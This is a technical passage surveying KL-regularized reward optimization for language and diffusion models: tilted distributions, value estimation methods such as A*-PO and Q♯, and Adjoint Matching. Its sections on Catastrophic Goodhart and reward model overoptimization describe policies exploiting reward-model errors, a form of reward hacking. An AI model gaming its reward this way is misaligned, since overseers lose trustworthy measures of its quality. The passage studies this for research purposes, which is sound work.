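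| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.30 | 10 times |
| Tilted distribution, β = 0.47 | 2.15 | 2.30 | No limit |

The tilted distribution achieves a higher reward for the same KL by shifting probability toward the very highest scores. It makes a response that scores 5 standard deviations above average more than 4,500 times as likely. This is desirable if the score is right, but an extreme score may also be a sign of a reward model error.

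According to MIRI, quantilizers depend strongly on the base distribution, and they behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The limit multiplies when an agent makes several choices separately, so five choices with a limit of 10 each can make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely. None of these methods helps much if the reference model already behaves badly, since a fault in 5% of its responses could rise to 50% within a limit of 10.

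### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus an error, and the two are independent under the reference model. Tilting by their sum then tilts each separately, because exp((true + error)/β) factors into exp(true/β) and exp(error/β). By the variance formula, the expected true reward cannot decrease as β falls. If the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any increase in expected measured reward comes from the true reward.

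This argument requires Z to be finite. A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the measured reward has such a tail under the reference model, Z is infinite at every β, and the objective has no maximum.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then achieve any average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model as small as we like. For example, suppose the reference model gets a reward above t with probability 1/t². It then gets a reward above one million with probability 10⁻¹². A policy that raises this probability to 10⁻⁵ gains at least 10 in average reward, but it behaves differently so rarely that its KL is only 0.00015 nats. With a higher threshold, a smaller probability is enough for the same gain, and the KL is lower still.

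If the extreme rewards come from errors and the true reward is light-tailed, such a policy is almost no better than the reference model. A strong KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the divergence is already close to zero. Selecting only responses that score above a high threshold can also fail. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the selected responses are on average no better than unselected ones as the threshold rises.

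The penalty works much better when the error and the true reward are both light-tailed. If they are also independent and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimum's true reward provably grows without limit as β approaches zero.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02.

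These results suggest that extreme errors weren't a problem for those two models, but they don't establish that the errors are independent of the true reward. Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are, and warn that future reward sources could have heavy tails, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. A bounded reward would rule out this failure, but a policy could still exploit ordinary errors.

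### Measured curves

Measuring true reward is expensive if people have to judge every response. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores, called the gold reward, as the true reward. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the larger model's choices, then optimized policies against the proxies.

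The gold reward first rose and then fell, even as the proxy reward kept rising. This is called overoptimization. With d = √KL, the following curves fit the gold reward well:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. The first term of the best-of-n formula has the square-root shape from the theory, and the second term makes the curve peak at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

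Independent, light-tailed errors can't explain the decline, since they only reduce the gain. Mroueh derives a limit on the gold reward that includes a similar loss term, but has to assume that the proxy overestimates more as the policy moves away from the reference model. The decline therefore seems to come from the policy finding responses on which the proxy is systematically wrong.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, so the same KL distance doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as expected from the frontier, but didn't measurably improve the gold reward at that KL. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The result is still consistent with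 the theory, because the tilted distribution is guaranteed to be the best policy only for the reward it is given.

DPO and related methods show the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward and found that the formula from reinforcement learning fit them well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for the policies' tendency to write longer answers changed the trade between win rate and KL but didn't remove the decline.

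Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but not by a simple rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward. If M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, the true gain is at most

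σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit is again the square-root law. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about the rest, so a policy can do no better than choose the best relevant response among those compared. The independence assumption is very restrictive, since real reward models are useful because they generalize to new responses.

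The experiments nevertheless followed the predicted pattern. A 70-billion-parameter model provided the gold reward, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and the tilted distribution, which they approximated by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the peak gold reward under best-of-n grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), which explained 99.2% of the variation. Growth proportional to log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, while growth proportional to M explained only 57%. Random errors in about a third of the labels made the fit slightly worse but didn't change the pattern. The experiments used no human labelers or trained policies, so a real training run could peak elsewhere.

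In their theory, the best KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only about 4.6 nats. If 1% of responses are relevant to a typical prompt, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the true gain by about 45%.

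## Can the optimal value be estimated from the reference model alone?

In principle, yes. By the path-integral formula, the optimal value V*(x) of a prompt is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. A developer can draw N of them, score them, and compute

V̂(x) = β · log((1/N) · Σ_i exp(r(x, y_i)/β)).

None of this involves the fine-tuned policy, so it can all happen before training starts. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that the estimate approaches the average reward of the sample when β is very large and the best reward in the sample when β is very small.

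PPO's value network, or critic, is harder to train because it predicts how well the current policy will do, which changes with every policy update. The optimal value stays fixed throughout training because the reference model does. The targets for estimating it are also actual rewards, whereas Z-learning builds its targets from its own earlier estimates. However, the formula can require many samples.

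### When the reference model rarely succeeds

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time. Eight samples from it will all be wrong 92% of the time.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Estimate if all eight fail | 0 | 0 |
| Estimate if one succeeds | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| Average estimate | 0.06 | 0.02 |

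At β = 0.1, the estimate is usually far too low and occasionally far too high. The logarithm also makes it too low on average. The sample average of exp(r/β) is an unbiased estimate of the desirability z, which is 221 here. Eight failures give an average of 1, and one success in eight gives 2,754. Taking logarithms turns these into 0 and 7.9, which shrinks the rare large average far more than the common small one. The average of the logarithms is therefore lower than the logarithm of the average, a case of Jensen's inequality.

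*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) bounds this bias. If no reward is negative, the average of log ẑ is too low by at most Var(exp(r/β))/(2N), so doubling the sample halves the bound. In the example at β = 0.5, this limits the bias of V̂ to 0.013, and the actual bias is 0.008. At β = 0.1, the bound is about 30,000, which is too large to be useful because the value can't exceed 1.

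Importance sampling theory, which covers using samples from one distribution to estimate averages under another, gives a more informative guide to the sample size. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that in fairly general settings, the required number of samples is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. In the example at β = 0.1, the tilted distribution is 4.6 nats from the reference model, so the estimate needs about 95 samples. This is close to the 100 attempts the reference model needs on average for one success. An optimum 10 nats away would require about 22,000 samples per prompt. At β = 0.5, the divergence is only 0.08 nats. Eight samples still usually give an estimate of 0, but the error is only 0.03.

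### Computing the values before training

*Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (Brantley, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces A*-PO, which uses these estimates instead of a critic. A*-PO first draws eight responses per training prompt from the reference model and uses them to compute V̂ for each prompt. This stage needs no gradients, so it can run in parallel on fast text-generation software.

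The second stage trains the policy. In each round, the current policy writes one response per prompt, and a few gradient steps reduce

(β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − (r(x, y) − V̂(x)))².

This loss comes from the same rearrangement of the tilted distribution as DPO: β · log(π*/π_ref) = r − V*. The method is named after r − V*, which is called the optimal advantage. If V̂ is exact, the optimal policy makes the loss zero for every response, whichever policy generated it. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt so that V* cancels, while A*-PO estimates V* and can learn from a single response per prompt.

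Brantley and colleagues compared A*-PO with PPO and two methods that need several responses per prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) measures each response against the others in its group, and REBEL fits the difference in reward between two responses. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 competition problems. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters, which solved 62.8% of the test problems before training:

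| Method | Hours | Peak memory | KL from reference | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 | 74.4% |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 | 73.2% |
| REBEL | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 | 74.6% |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 | 76.2% |

The hours for A*-PO include the first stage. On smaller models, A*-PO was again the fastest and stayed closest to the reference model, but its accuracy was about the same as the other methods'. With responses of up to 16,384 tokens, A*-PO took 49 hours to train, compared with 88 for PPO and 90 for GRPO. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems was 21.6% for A*-PO, 21.5% for PPO and 21.0% for GRPO. With 32 attempts per problem, PPO solved 55.0% of the problems and A*-PO solved 50.8%. The main advantage of A*-PO is therefore its speed.

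The first stage also identifies problems that the reference model failed in all eight attempts. Dropping them shortened training by 28% without lowering accuracy. These problems may still be solvable, as in the 1% example, but a policy that starts from the reference model would rarely get a reward on them.

Brantley and colleagues also prove that the method approaches the optimal policy without any special exploration if the reference model solves every training problem with probability at least v > 0. The part of the error that comes from V̂ depends on the smaller of exp(1/β) − 1 and 1/v. For v = 0.01 and β = 0.1, these are about 22,000 and 100, so a modest success rate removes the exponential dependence on 1/β.

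### Two penalty coefficients in one algorithm

The proof uses a single β, but the experiments used β = 1/2 to compute the values and β = 0.001 to train the policy. For a problem with a 1% success rate, the optimal value is 0.03 when β = 1/2 and 0.995 when β = 0.001. Combining V̂ = 0.03 with β = 0.001 gives the loss an impossible target, because every correct answer would have to become about 10⁴²¹ times as likely, while the total probability of correct answers can increase by a factor of at most 100.

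Training works anyway because of where the samples come from. Let b be any number that doesn't depend on the sampled response, such as V̂(x). If the current policy π writes the responses, the expected gradient of the loss is

2β · E_π[(β · log(π/π_ref) − r + b) · ∇log π].

The contribution of b is 2β · b · E_π[∇log π], which is zero because the probabilities of all responses always sum to one. The rest is −2β times the gradient of the usual penalized objective. With strictly on-policy samples, A*-PO therefore follows, on average, the gradient of the objective at β = 0.001, whatever β it used for the values.

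In this role, V̂ is a baseline in the reinforcement learning sense. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged if, given the prompt, it is independent of the response, though it does change the variance. When the policy usually solves a problem, a baseline near the policy's average reward on that problem keeps ordinary successes from causing large updates, so the gradient is less noisy.

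In two of Brantley and colleagues' tests, training reward and test accuracy improved as N increased, with accuracy leveling off at about eight samples, and as the β used for the values fell from infinity toward 1/8. Less noise could explain both results, so they need not mean that training was getting closer to the right optimum. But A*-PO takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the samples no longer come from exactly the current policy, so errors in V̂ can also change the direction of training.

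### What changes when the samples are old

Large training systems often learn from responses that an earlier version of the policy generated, because waiting for new ones would leave hardware idle. The average of ∇log π is zero only over responses from the current policy π, so with older responses the baseline affects the expected gradient.

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, work out the effect when the old policy both writes the responses and serves as the reference. Let ρ be the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability. At the minimum of the loss,

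log ρ + τ · ρ = (r − b)/β,

where τ is the same for all responses to a prompt and makes the probabilities sum to one. If b is exactly V*, then τ = 0 and the result is the tilted distribution. If b is too low, τ is positive, and the extra term limits how much the best responses gain. If b is too high, τ is negative and the policy concentrates on them even more than the tilted distribution does.

Optimal values fall as β rises, so computing them with a larger β makes b too low and the policy more cautious. For example, if the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time, the tilted distribution at β = 0.2 solves it 94% of the time. If we train at β = 0.2 but compute the value at β = 0.5, the equation above gives a policy that solves it 75% of the time. Sakhi and colleagues argue that this caution is why using two coefficients makes training more stable. They replace the second coefficient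 with the rule b = (average reward of the group) − β, which guarantees that τ is positive. In their experiments, this method was less sensitive to β and to old samples.

Ritter and colleagues designed OAPL to learn from old samples. It estimates V* from the responses of a lagging copy of the policy, uses that copy as the reference, and updates it only occasionally. In coding experiments, the copy was up to 400 gradient updates behind, and the trained model still matched one trained with a version of GRPO on about three times as many responses. *KARL* (2026) reports stable training with the same method on large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. But each update of the copy also moves the reference, so the penalty no longer keeps the policy near the original model. If every round reached its optimum, k rounds at β would be equivalent to one round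 at β/k.

Cheng and colleagues keep the original reference model and use one β throughout. The target for a response's log-probability depends on its reward, its reference probability and V̂, but not on which policy wrote it. Their method can therefore train on a mixture of demonstrations, wrong answers, reference samples and old policy samples. In their experiments, the accuracy of V̂ clearly mattered. Estimating it from 32 reference samples instead of 8, with the training data unchanged, raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 42.4% to 45.3%. When the total was fixed at 40 responses per prompt, the best split they tested was 24 from the reference model and 16 from the policy.

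### Estimating the value of an unfinished response

A*-PO needs one value per prompt, but guiding generation token by token requires a value for every prefix, and sampling many completions of each prefix would be far too slow. Q♯, the method from Zhou and colleagues that solved the path-finding task, instead trains a network to predict these values.

Their theorem applies the path-integral formula to every prefix s, which is valid because each token leads to exactly one next prefix. The optimal value of s therefore depends only on the distribution of rewards that the reference model gets when it continues from s, so Q♯ learns that distribution. For pass/fail rewards, it is a single probability p(s), which the network can learn from prefixes labeled by whether the reference model's completion was correct. The desirability follows as

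z(s) = 1 − p(s) + p(s) · exp(1/β).

For other rewards, the network can predict a histogram of the reward. Neither prediction depends on β, so a developer can train the network once and choose β when generating text.

The network must also be accurate on prefixes that the reference model rarely generates, since guided generation will reach them. Zhou and colleagues therefore generate the start of a response with the guided policy, then switch at a random point to the reference model to finish it. They add the result to the data, retrain the network, and repeat. Two rounds were enough in their experiments.

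With a 1-billion-parameter value network and β = 0.1, they tested Q♯ on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They compared it with Controlled Decoding (CD), which guides the model by expected reward:

| | Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's accuracy | 69.1% | 43.9% |
| Accuracy with CD | 77.8% | 45.3% |
| Accuracy with Q♯ | 78.4% | 46.7% |
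| KL with CD (nats) | 6.39 | 26.8 |
| KL with Q♯ (nats) | 2.65 | 8.69 |

The two methods differ more in KL than in accuracy. The same small network also guided a 70-billion-parameter model, raising its accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%. Predicting the distribution of rewards gave slightly higher validation accuracy than fitting exp(r/β) by ordinary regression (82.3% against 81.4% on GSM8K, and 67.4% against 65.4% on MATH).

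### Why expected reward is the wrong guide

CD multiplies the reference probability of a token by exp(Q/β), where Q is the average reward the reference model gets after choosing that token. Value Augmented Sampling (VAS) uses the same quantity. The optimal rule averages exp(r/β) rather than the reward r itself.

Zhou and colleagues give a simple example in which this difference reverses the choice. Going left always earns 0.1. After going right, the reference model earns 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward is 0.05. As β approaches zero, CD always goes left and earns 0.1, while the optimal policy goes right and then steers toward the reward of 1. If the reference model goes each way half the time, then at β = 0.1 CD goes left 62% of the time and the optimal policy goes right 99.8% of the time.

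They also state that CD can end up further from the reference model than the optimal policy does, with a KL divergence of log(1/p_L) compared with log(1/p_R), where p_L and p_R are the reference probabilities of going left and right. These formulas count only the first choice. Steering toward the reward after going right adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, to the optimal policy's divergence, so CD's total is higher only if p_L is less than a twentieth of p_R.

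When rewards are pass/fail, CD ranks tokens correctly because both rules favor the token with the higher chance of success. This may be why CD also solved the path-finding task, on which DPO's accuracy fell to zero. But CD can still shift the odds by the wrong amount. The table shows how much each rule multiplies the odds of token A against token B at β = 0.1.

| Chance of success after A | After B | Optimal rule | Expected reward |
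|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.0 | 2,981 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 9.6 | 1.09 |

Using expected reward as the value shifts the policy far too much when success is common and barely shifts it when success is rare. The excessive shifts could account for much of CD's high KL divergence.

This distinction is easy to overlook in practice. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* states the optimal rule in terms of V* but trains its network to predict plain rewards, using responses from existing datasets, so the network learns something closer to CD's Q. Its guidance still raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on harmful requests from −6.5 to 16.3, as measured by a separate reward model. Guidance by expected reward can therefore improve a model without producing the policy that the penalized objective defines.

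### An exact value from a single response

A policy that is better than the reference model produces high-reward responses more often, and we can correct for the change. For a response y from any policy π that can write everything the reference model can, define

v(y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The average of exp(v(y)/β) over responses from π is still exactly z(x), because the log-ratio compensates for π choosing some responses more often.

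If π is the optimal policy, its log-ratio is (r − V*)/β, so v(y) = V* for every response, and a single response is enough to compute V*, even a low-reward one. In the earlier example about whether 91 is prime, "Definitely no" has a reward of 2 and a log-ratio of 0.76, while "Definitely yes" has a reward of 0 and a log-ratio of −1.24. Both give 1.24, the optimal value of the prompt.

In *Path integral control and state-dependent feedback*, Thijssen and Kappen (2015) proved this for controlled systems in continuous time. The path of an optimally controlled system is random, but its total cost, including the correction for the control, is always the same. They also showed that the estimate improves gradually as the controller does. If the squared difference between a controller and the optimal one, added up over time, never exceeds ε, then the fraction of samples that are effectively useful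 is more than 1 − ε. Since finding the optimal controller is the original problem, they suggest starting with a rough one, using its samples to improve it, and then sampling again with the improved controller.

Sampling from even a mediocre policy improves the estimate a lot. For the problem with a 1% success rate at β = 0.1, suppose a partly trained policy succeeds half the time without changing the relative odds among correct answers or among wrong ones. Eight samples from this policy contain between two and six successes 93% of the time, which gives an estimate between 0.47 and 0.58. The true value is 0.54, whereas eight samples from the reference model usually gave an estimate of 0.

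*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses this correction to estimate log Z from a group of the current policy's responses. The correction is fragile for long responses because it exponentiates the log-ratio, which is a sum over tokens. In a 1,000-token response, an error of +0.01 in each token's log-ratio would multiply the response's weight by about 22,000.

### Training until the values agree

The zero-variance result also gives a way to train without knowing V*. If v(y) is the same for every response, the policy is optimal, so an algorithm can adjust the policy to reduce the differences in v(y) between responses. A*-PO compares each v(y) with a value fixed in advance, while other methods compute the comparison value during training.

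Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, treats the policy that wrote the responses as the reference and lets the unknown value be whatever constant fits best. That constant is

(average reward) + β · KL(sampling policy ‖ trained policy),

and the loss becomes proportional to the variance of v(y). Both terms are ordinary averages, so rare successes no longer dominate through an exponential. At the optimum, the constant equals V*. Estimating it for whole responses still takes several of them per prompt. For long tasks where that is too expensive, Zhang applies the method to individual tokens, whose KL divergence can be computed from the two next-token distributions.

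*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses several responses from the current policy. For each response, the method subtracts the average v of the others from its reward and trains β times the log-ratio to match the difference. Do and colleagues prove that only the optimal policy can match its own advantages exactly, and that with on-policy samples the expected gradient equals that of the penalized objective. The target changes during training, as a PPO critic's does, but needs no extra network. As the policy approaches the optimum, every v approaches V*, so their average approaches the value that A*-PO tries to estimate at the start. Do and colleagues report better results than existing methods on math and coding tasks.

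KL-regularized Q-learning (KLQ) builds the same relation into the network. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, define the value of a token as

Q(s, a) = β · log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s),

and train Q to predict the rewards still to come, minus future penalties. Since the policy is part of Q, improving these predictions changes the policy as well. The method starts with the reference model's probabilities, but its V is a randomly initialized output that learns from the current policy's responses. Brown and colleagues prove that its idealized updates match those of a modified PPO that penalizes divergence from the previous policy. With 1-billion-parameter models, it optimized the penalized objective about as well as PPO on summarization and dialogue, and a language model acting as judge preferred its responses.

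### Correcting the estimates during generation

Q♯ has no way to correct its value network's mistakes while it writes. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo does, at the cost of generating many responses in parallel. Each unfinished response, called a particle, chooses its next token with probability proportional to π_ref(a|s) · ẑ(s + a), where ẑ is an estimate of the desirability, known as the twist. The algorithm then multiplies the particle's weight by

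Σ_a π_ref(a|s) · ẑ(s + a) / ẑ(s).

From time to time it drops particles with low weights and copies particles with high weights. For complete responses, it replaces ẑ with the exact exp(r/β), so the weights correct earlier errors. With enough particles, the responses follow the tilted distribution even if the twist is inaccurate.

If ẑ is exact, the linear Bellman equation makes each of these factors equal to 1, so all particles keep the same weight and one particle samples as accurately as a thousand. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes this as a zero-variance sampler and learns the twist in repeated rounds. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) identifies the best twist as the exponentiated optimal value.

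Learning a good twist is hardest when the reference model rarely produces high-reward outputs. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) found this in text generation with strict constraints. It repeatedly refines the base model through self-distillation, training it on its own improved outputs. This made the twist easier to learn, and a small twist network with only a few particles then produced much better samples.

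## How does the theory carry over to image models?

Each sampling step of a diffusion model slightly changes the whole picture, from pure noise X₀ at time 0 to an image X₁ at time 1. If X_t is the noisy image at time t, then the noisy image a short time h later is

X_t + h · b(X_t, t) + √h · σ(t) · ε.

The drift b comes from the trained network and makes the image less noisy. The last term adds fresh noise, where ε has a standard normal distribution and σ(t) sets the amount. In control terms, the state is the current noisy image, the passive dynamics are the reference model's sampler, and the reward r(X₁) is given only for the finished image.

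### Fine-tuning as steering

Fine-tuning changes the network, and so changes the drift from b to b + u. The noise stays the same. Under both models, the next noisy image has a normal distribution with variance σ²h, and the two means are h · u apart. The KL divergence between normal distributions with equal variances is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, which here is h · |u|²/(2σ²). Adding up the steps gives the divergence between the two models' paths from noise to image:

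KL(paths) = E[∫₀¹ |u(X_t, t)|² / (2σ(t)²) dt].

*Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) derives the same result for a finite number of steps, which is how real samplers run. The penalty at each step is proportional to the squared difference between the outputs of the fine-tuned and reference networks, so it is easy to compute.

The KL penalty for steering is larger when there is less noise. Halving σ quadruples the penalty for the same u, and with no noise, any steering has an infinite penalty. Kappen let the designer choose the control cost, but the equation became linear only if that cost was inversely proportional to the noise. The KL penalty meets this condition automatically. Stamatescu (2026), in *The response field approach to path integral control*, still lists it as a key condition of the theory.

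The linear Bellman equation now says that z(x, t), the desirability of noisy image x at time t, is the average of z one step later under the reference model. For a very short step, this becomes

∂z/∂t + b · ∇z + (σ²/2) · Δz = 0, with z(x, 1) = exp(r(x)/β).

Here ∇z is the vector of derivatives of z with respect to x, and Δz is the sum of its second derivatives. The same equation written for V* has the extra term (σ²/2β) · |∇V*|², which makes it nonlinear. Because the equation for z is linear, the sum of two solutions is also a solution, which helps later when combining models.

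The solution is the path-integral formula, known in continuous time as the Feynman–Kac formula:

z(x, t) = E_p[exp(r(X₁)/β) | X_t = x].

As before, the optimal controller multiplies the probability of each next state by its desirability. Over a tiny step, log z is almost a straight line, and multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a straight line shifts its mean without changing its variance. The optimal added drift is therefore

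u*(x, t) = σ(t)² · ∇log z(x, t).

Wang and Wang (2026) write this as (σ²/β) · ∇V* in *Generalized Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control and FBSDEs*. Todorov's controller could choose any distribution for the next state, but in continuous time this freedom doesn't help, because the best choice only shifts the drift.

A color image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 coordinates, so nobody can solve the equation on a grid as Todorov did for the parked car. Practical methods have to estimate ∇log z in other ways.

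### When to commit to one outcome

The amount of noise affects when the optimal controller should choose between two equally good outcomes. Kappen's example is a particle that has to pass through one of two narrow slits, at +1 and −1. Random noise with variance ν per unit of time pushes the particle up and down, and T is the time left before it reaches the slits. The desirability is then the sum of two bell curves, one centered on each slit, and the optimal drift is

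u = (1/T) · (tanh(x/(νT)) − x),

where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1.

Suppose ν = 1 and the particle is at x = 0.5. With T = 2, the optimal drift is −0.13, which steers the particle toward the middle, away from the nearer slit. With T = 0.5, it is +0.52, toward the nearer slit. The change comes at νT = 1. Before that, the remaining noise could easily carry the particle to either slit, so steering toward one isn't worth the control effort. Without noise, the optimal drift at T = 2 would be +0.25, toward the nearer slit. More noise therefore delays the choice. Kappen calls this symmetry breaking, a term from physics for a system settling into one of several equivalent states.

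Applying this result to denoising is only an inference, because Kappen did not study image generation and a diffusion model's own drift already pulls toward realistic images. If the slits are at +d and −d, the change comes at νT = d², so the farther apart the outcomes are, the earlier the controller must choose. By analogy, a sampler should settle large differences, such as cat or dog, while there is still a lot of noise, and small ones, such as the texture of the fur, near the end. This agrees with an observation in *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) that the content of an image is mainly determined at high noise levels.

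### The starting-point bias

If fine-tuning changes only the drift, the optimal controller generally doesn't produce the tilted distribution, because X₀ keeps its original distribution.

Suppose an image is a single number. The starting point X₀ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the sampler adds independent normal noise with the same mean and variance to get X₁. The reference model's outputs are then normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the reward is a · x for some constant a, and β = 1, the target is this distribution tilted by exp(a · x), which is normal with mean a and variance 1.

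From a given starting point x₀, the reference model's outputs have mean x₀ and variance 1/2. Tilting this narrower distribution moves its mean by only a/2, so the optimal controller adds a/2 whatever the starting point. The average output is therefore a/2, half the target. Reaching the target would also require making favorable starting points more common, which the controller cannot do.

In general, the optimal controller gives a pair of starting point and image the probability

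p(x₀, x₁) · exp(r(x₁)/β) / z(x₀, 0).

The tilted distribution would divide by the same constant Z for every pair. Dividing by z(x₀, 0) instead cancels the advantage of good starting points. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls this the initial value function bias. It is worst for a sampler without noise, because X₀ then completely determines the image and fine-tuning under this penalty cannot change anything.

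A language model also has a fixed starting point, the prompt, but this causes no bias. The user chooses the prompt, and the target is a separate tilted distribution for each prompt, so dividing by z(x) is correct. An image model's starting noise is drawn at random, and the target is a distribution over images after averaging over that noise. We could create the same bias in the earlier example about whether 91 is prime by fixing the first word's probabilities at one half each. The best policy would then answer "Definitely no" 44% of the time instead of 53%.

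In an image model, the penalty, which measures the divergence between paths, can also be larger than the divergence between outputs, because many paths can lead to the same image. The two divergences are equal in a language model, because a finished response determines every token choice that led to it. In the one-dimensional example, the penalty is a²/4 nats, while the divergence between the controlled outputs and the reference model's outputs is a²/8 nats.

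### Two ways to remove the bias

One remedy is to learn the starting distribution as well as the drift. The correct starting distribution is the original distribution of X₀ reweighted by z(x₀, 0). In the example, this moves the average starting point to a/2, and the controller adds the other a/2. The method in *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) learns both the starting distribution and the drift. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (Tang, 2024) analyzes the problem rigorously by solving the control problem first and then finding the best starting distribution. However, the developer needs another model to generate the new starting noise.

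Domingo-Enrich and colleagues instead make X₁ independent of X₀ under the reference model. Then z(x₀, 0) is the same for every starting point, and the controller produces exactly the tilted distribution. They call such a sampler memoryless. In the example, if a fraction s of the output's variance comes from the starting point, the controlled sampler has mean (1 − s) · a. A memoryless sampler has s = 0, so its mean is a.

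The same trained network can run with many different noise schedules. A sampler that adds more noise also removes more of it through the drift, so the distribution of noisy images at each time stays the same. For a model trained on mixtures of the form t · (image) + (1 − t) · (noise), the memoryless schedule is

σ(t) = √(2(1 − t)/t).

The noise level σ is 14 at t = 0.01, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.14 at t = 0.99. The heavy noise at the beginning erases all information about X₀. In practice, developers have to shift the formula for σ slightly, because σ is infinite at t = 0 and zero at t = 1, and the penalty divides by σ.

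DDPM, an early diffusion sampler, already has a schedule of this kind. Newer samplers usually add no noise, including those for flow matching models, which learn a velocity that carries noise to images. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned with the memoryless schedule above can then generate images with any schedule, including one without noise, and still follow the tilted distribution. Some noisier schedules are also memoryless but don't allow this switch.

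### Adjoint Matching

With a memoryless schedule, the remaining problem is to estimate ∇log z. Applying the Feynman–Kac formula directly would mean denoising every noisy image to completion many times, with all the sampling problems of the previous section. But pixel values, unlike text tokens, vary continuously, so if the reward model is a neural network, we can calculate how a small change to any pixel would affect the reward.

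Differentiating the Feynman–Kac formula gives

∇log z(x, t) = E*[J · ∇r(X₁)/β | X_t = x].

E* averages over paths of the optimally controlled model. The matrix J converts the reward's gradient at the finished image into a gradient at time t, using the derivatives of the reference model's drift along the path. The formula has no exponential weights because averaging over the optimal model's paths is equivalent to averaging over the reference model's paths with weights exp(r/β)/z.

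Since the optimal model is what we are looking for, Adjoint Matching uses paths from the current model and improves it repeatedly. Each round has four steps:

1. Generate images with the current model and the memoryless schedule, and store the paths.
2. Compute ∇r/β at each finished image.
3. Carry this gradient back along the path to every earlier time.
4. Train the network so that its added drift u matches σ² times the gradient at each point.

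The last step is ordinary regression with a squared error, because the paths and gradients are fixed targets. The method is named after the adjoint, which is what control theorists call a gradient carried backward through time.

In the one-dimensional example, the reference drift is zero and the reward's gradient is a everywhere. The target for u is therefore σ²a, which adds up to a/2 over the whole path. This control is optimal for that sampler, but it produces only half the intended shift because the sampler isn't memoryless. The algorithm finds the right control for a given noise schedule but can't correct a bad schedule.

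Older adjoint methods also propagate terms backward that depend on the current control. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that these terms average to zero at the optimum and drop them, which saves computation and can reduce noise. They prove that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected loss. The proof concerns the control itself, so it doesn't rule out poor solutions in the weights of a neural network.

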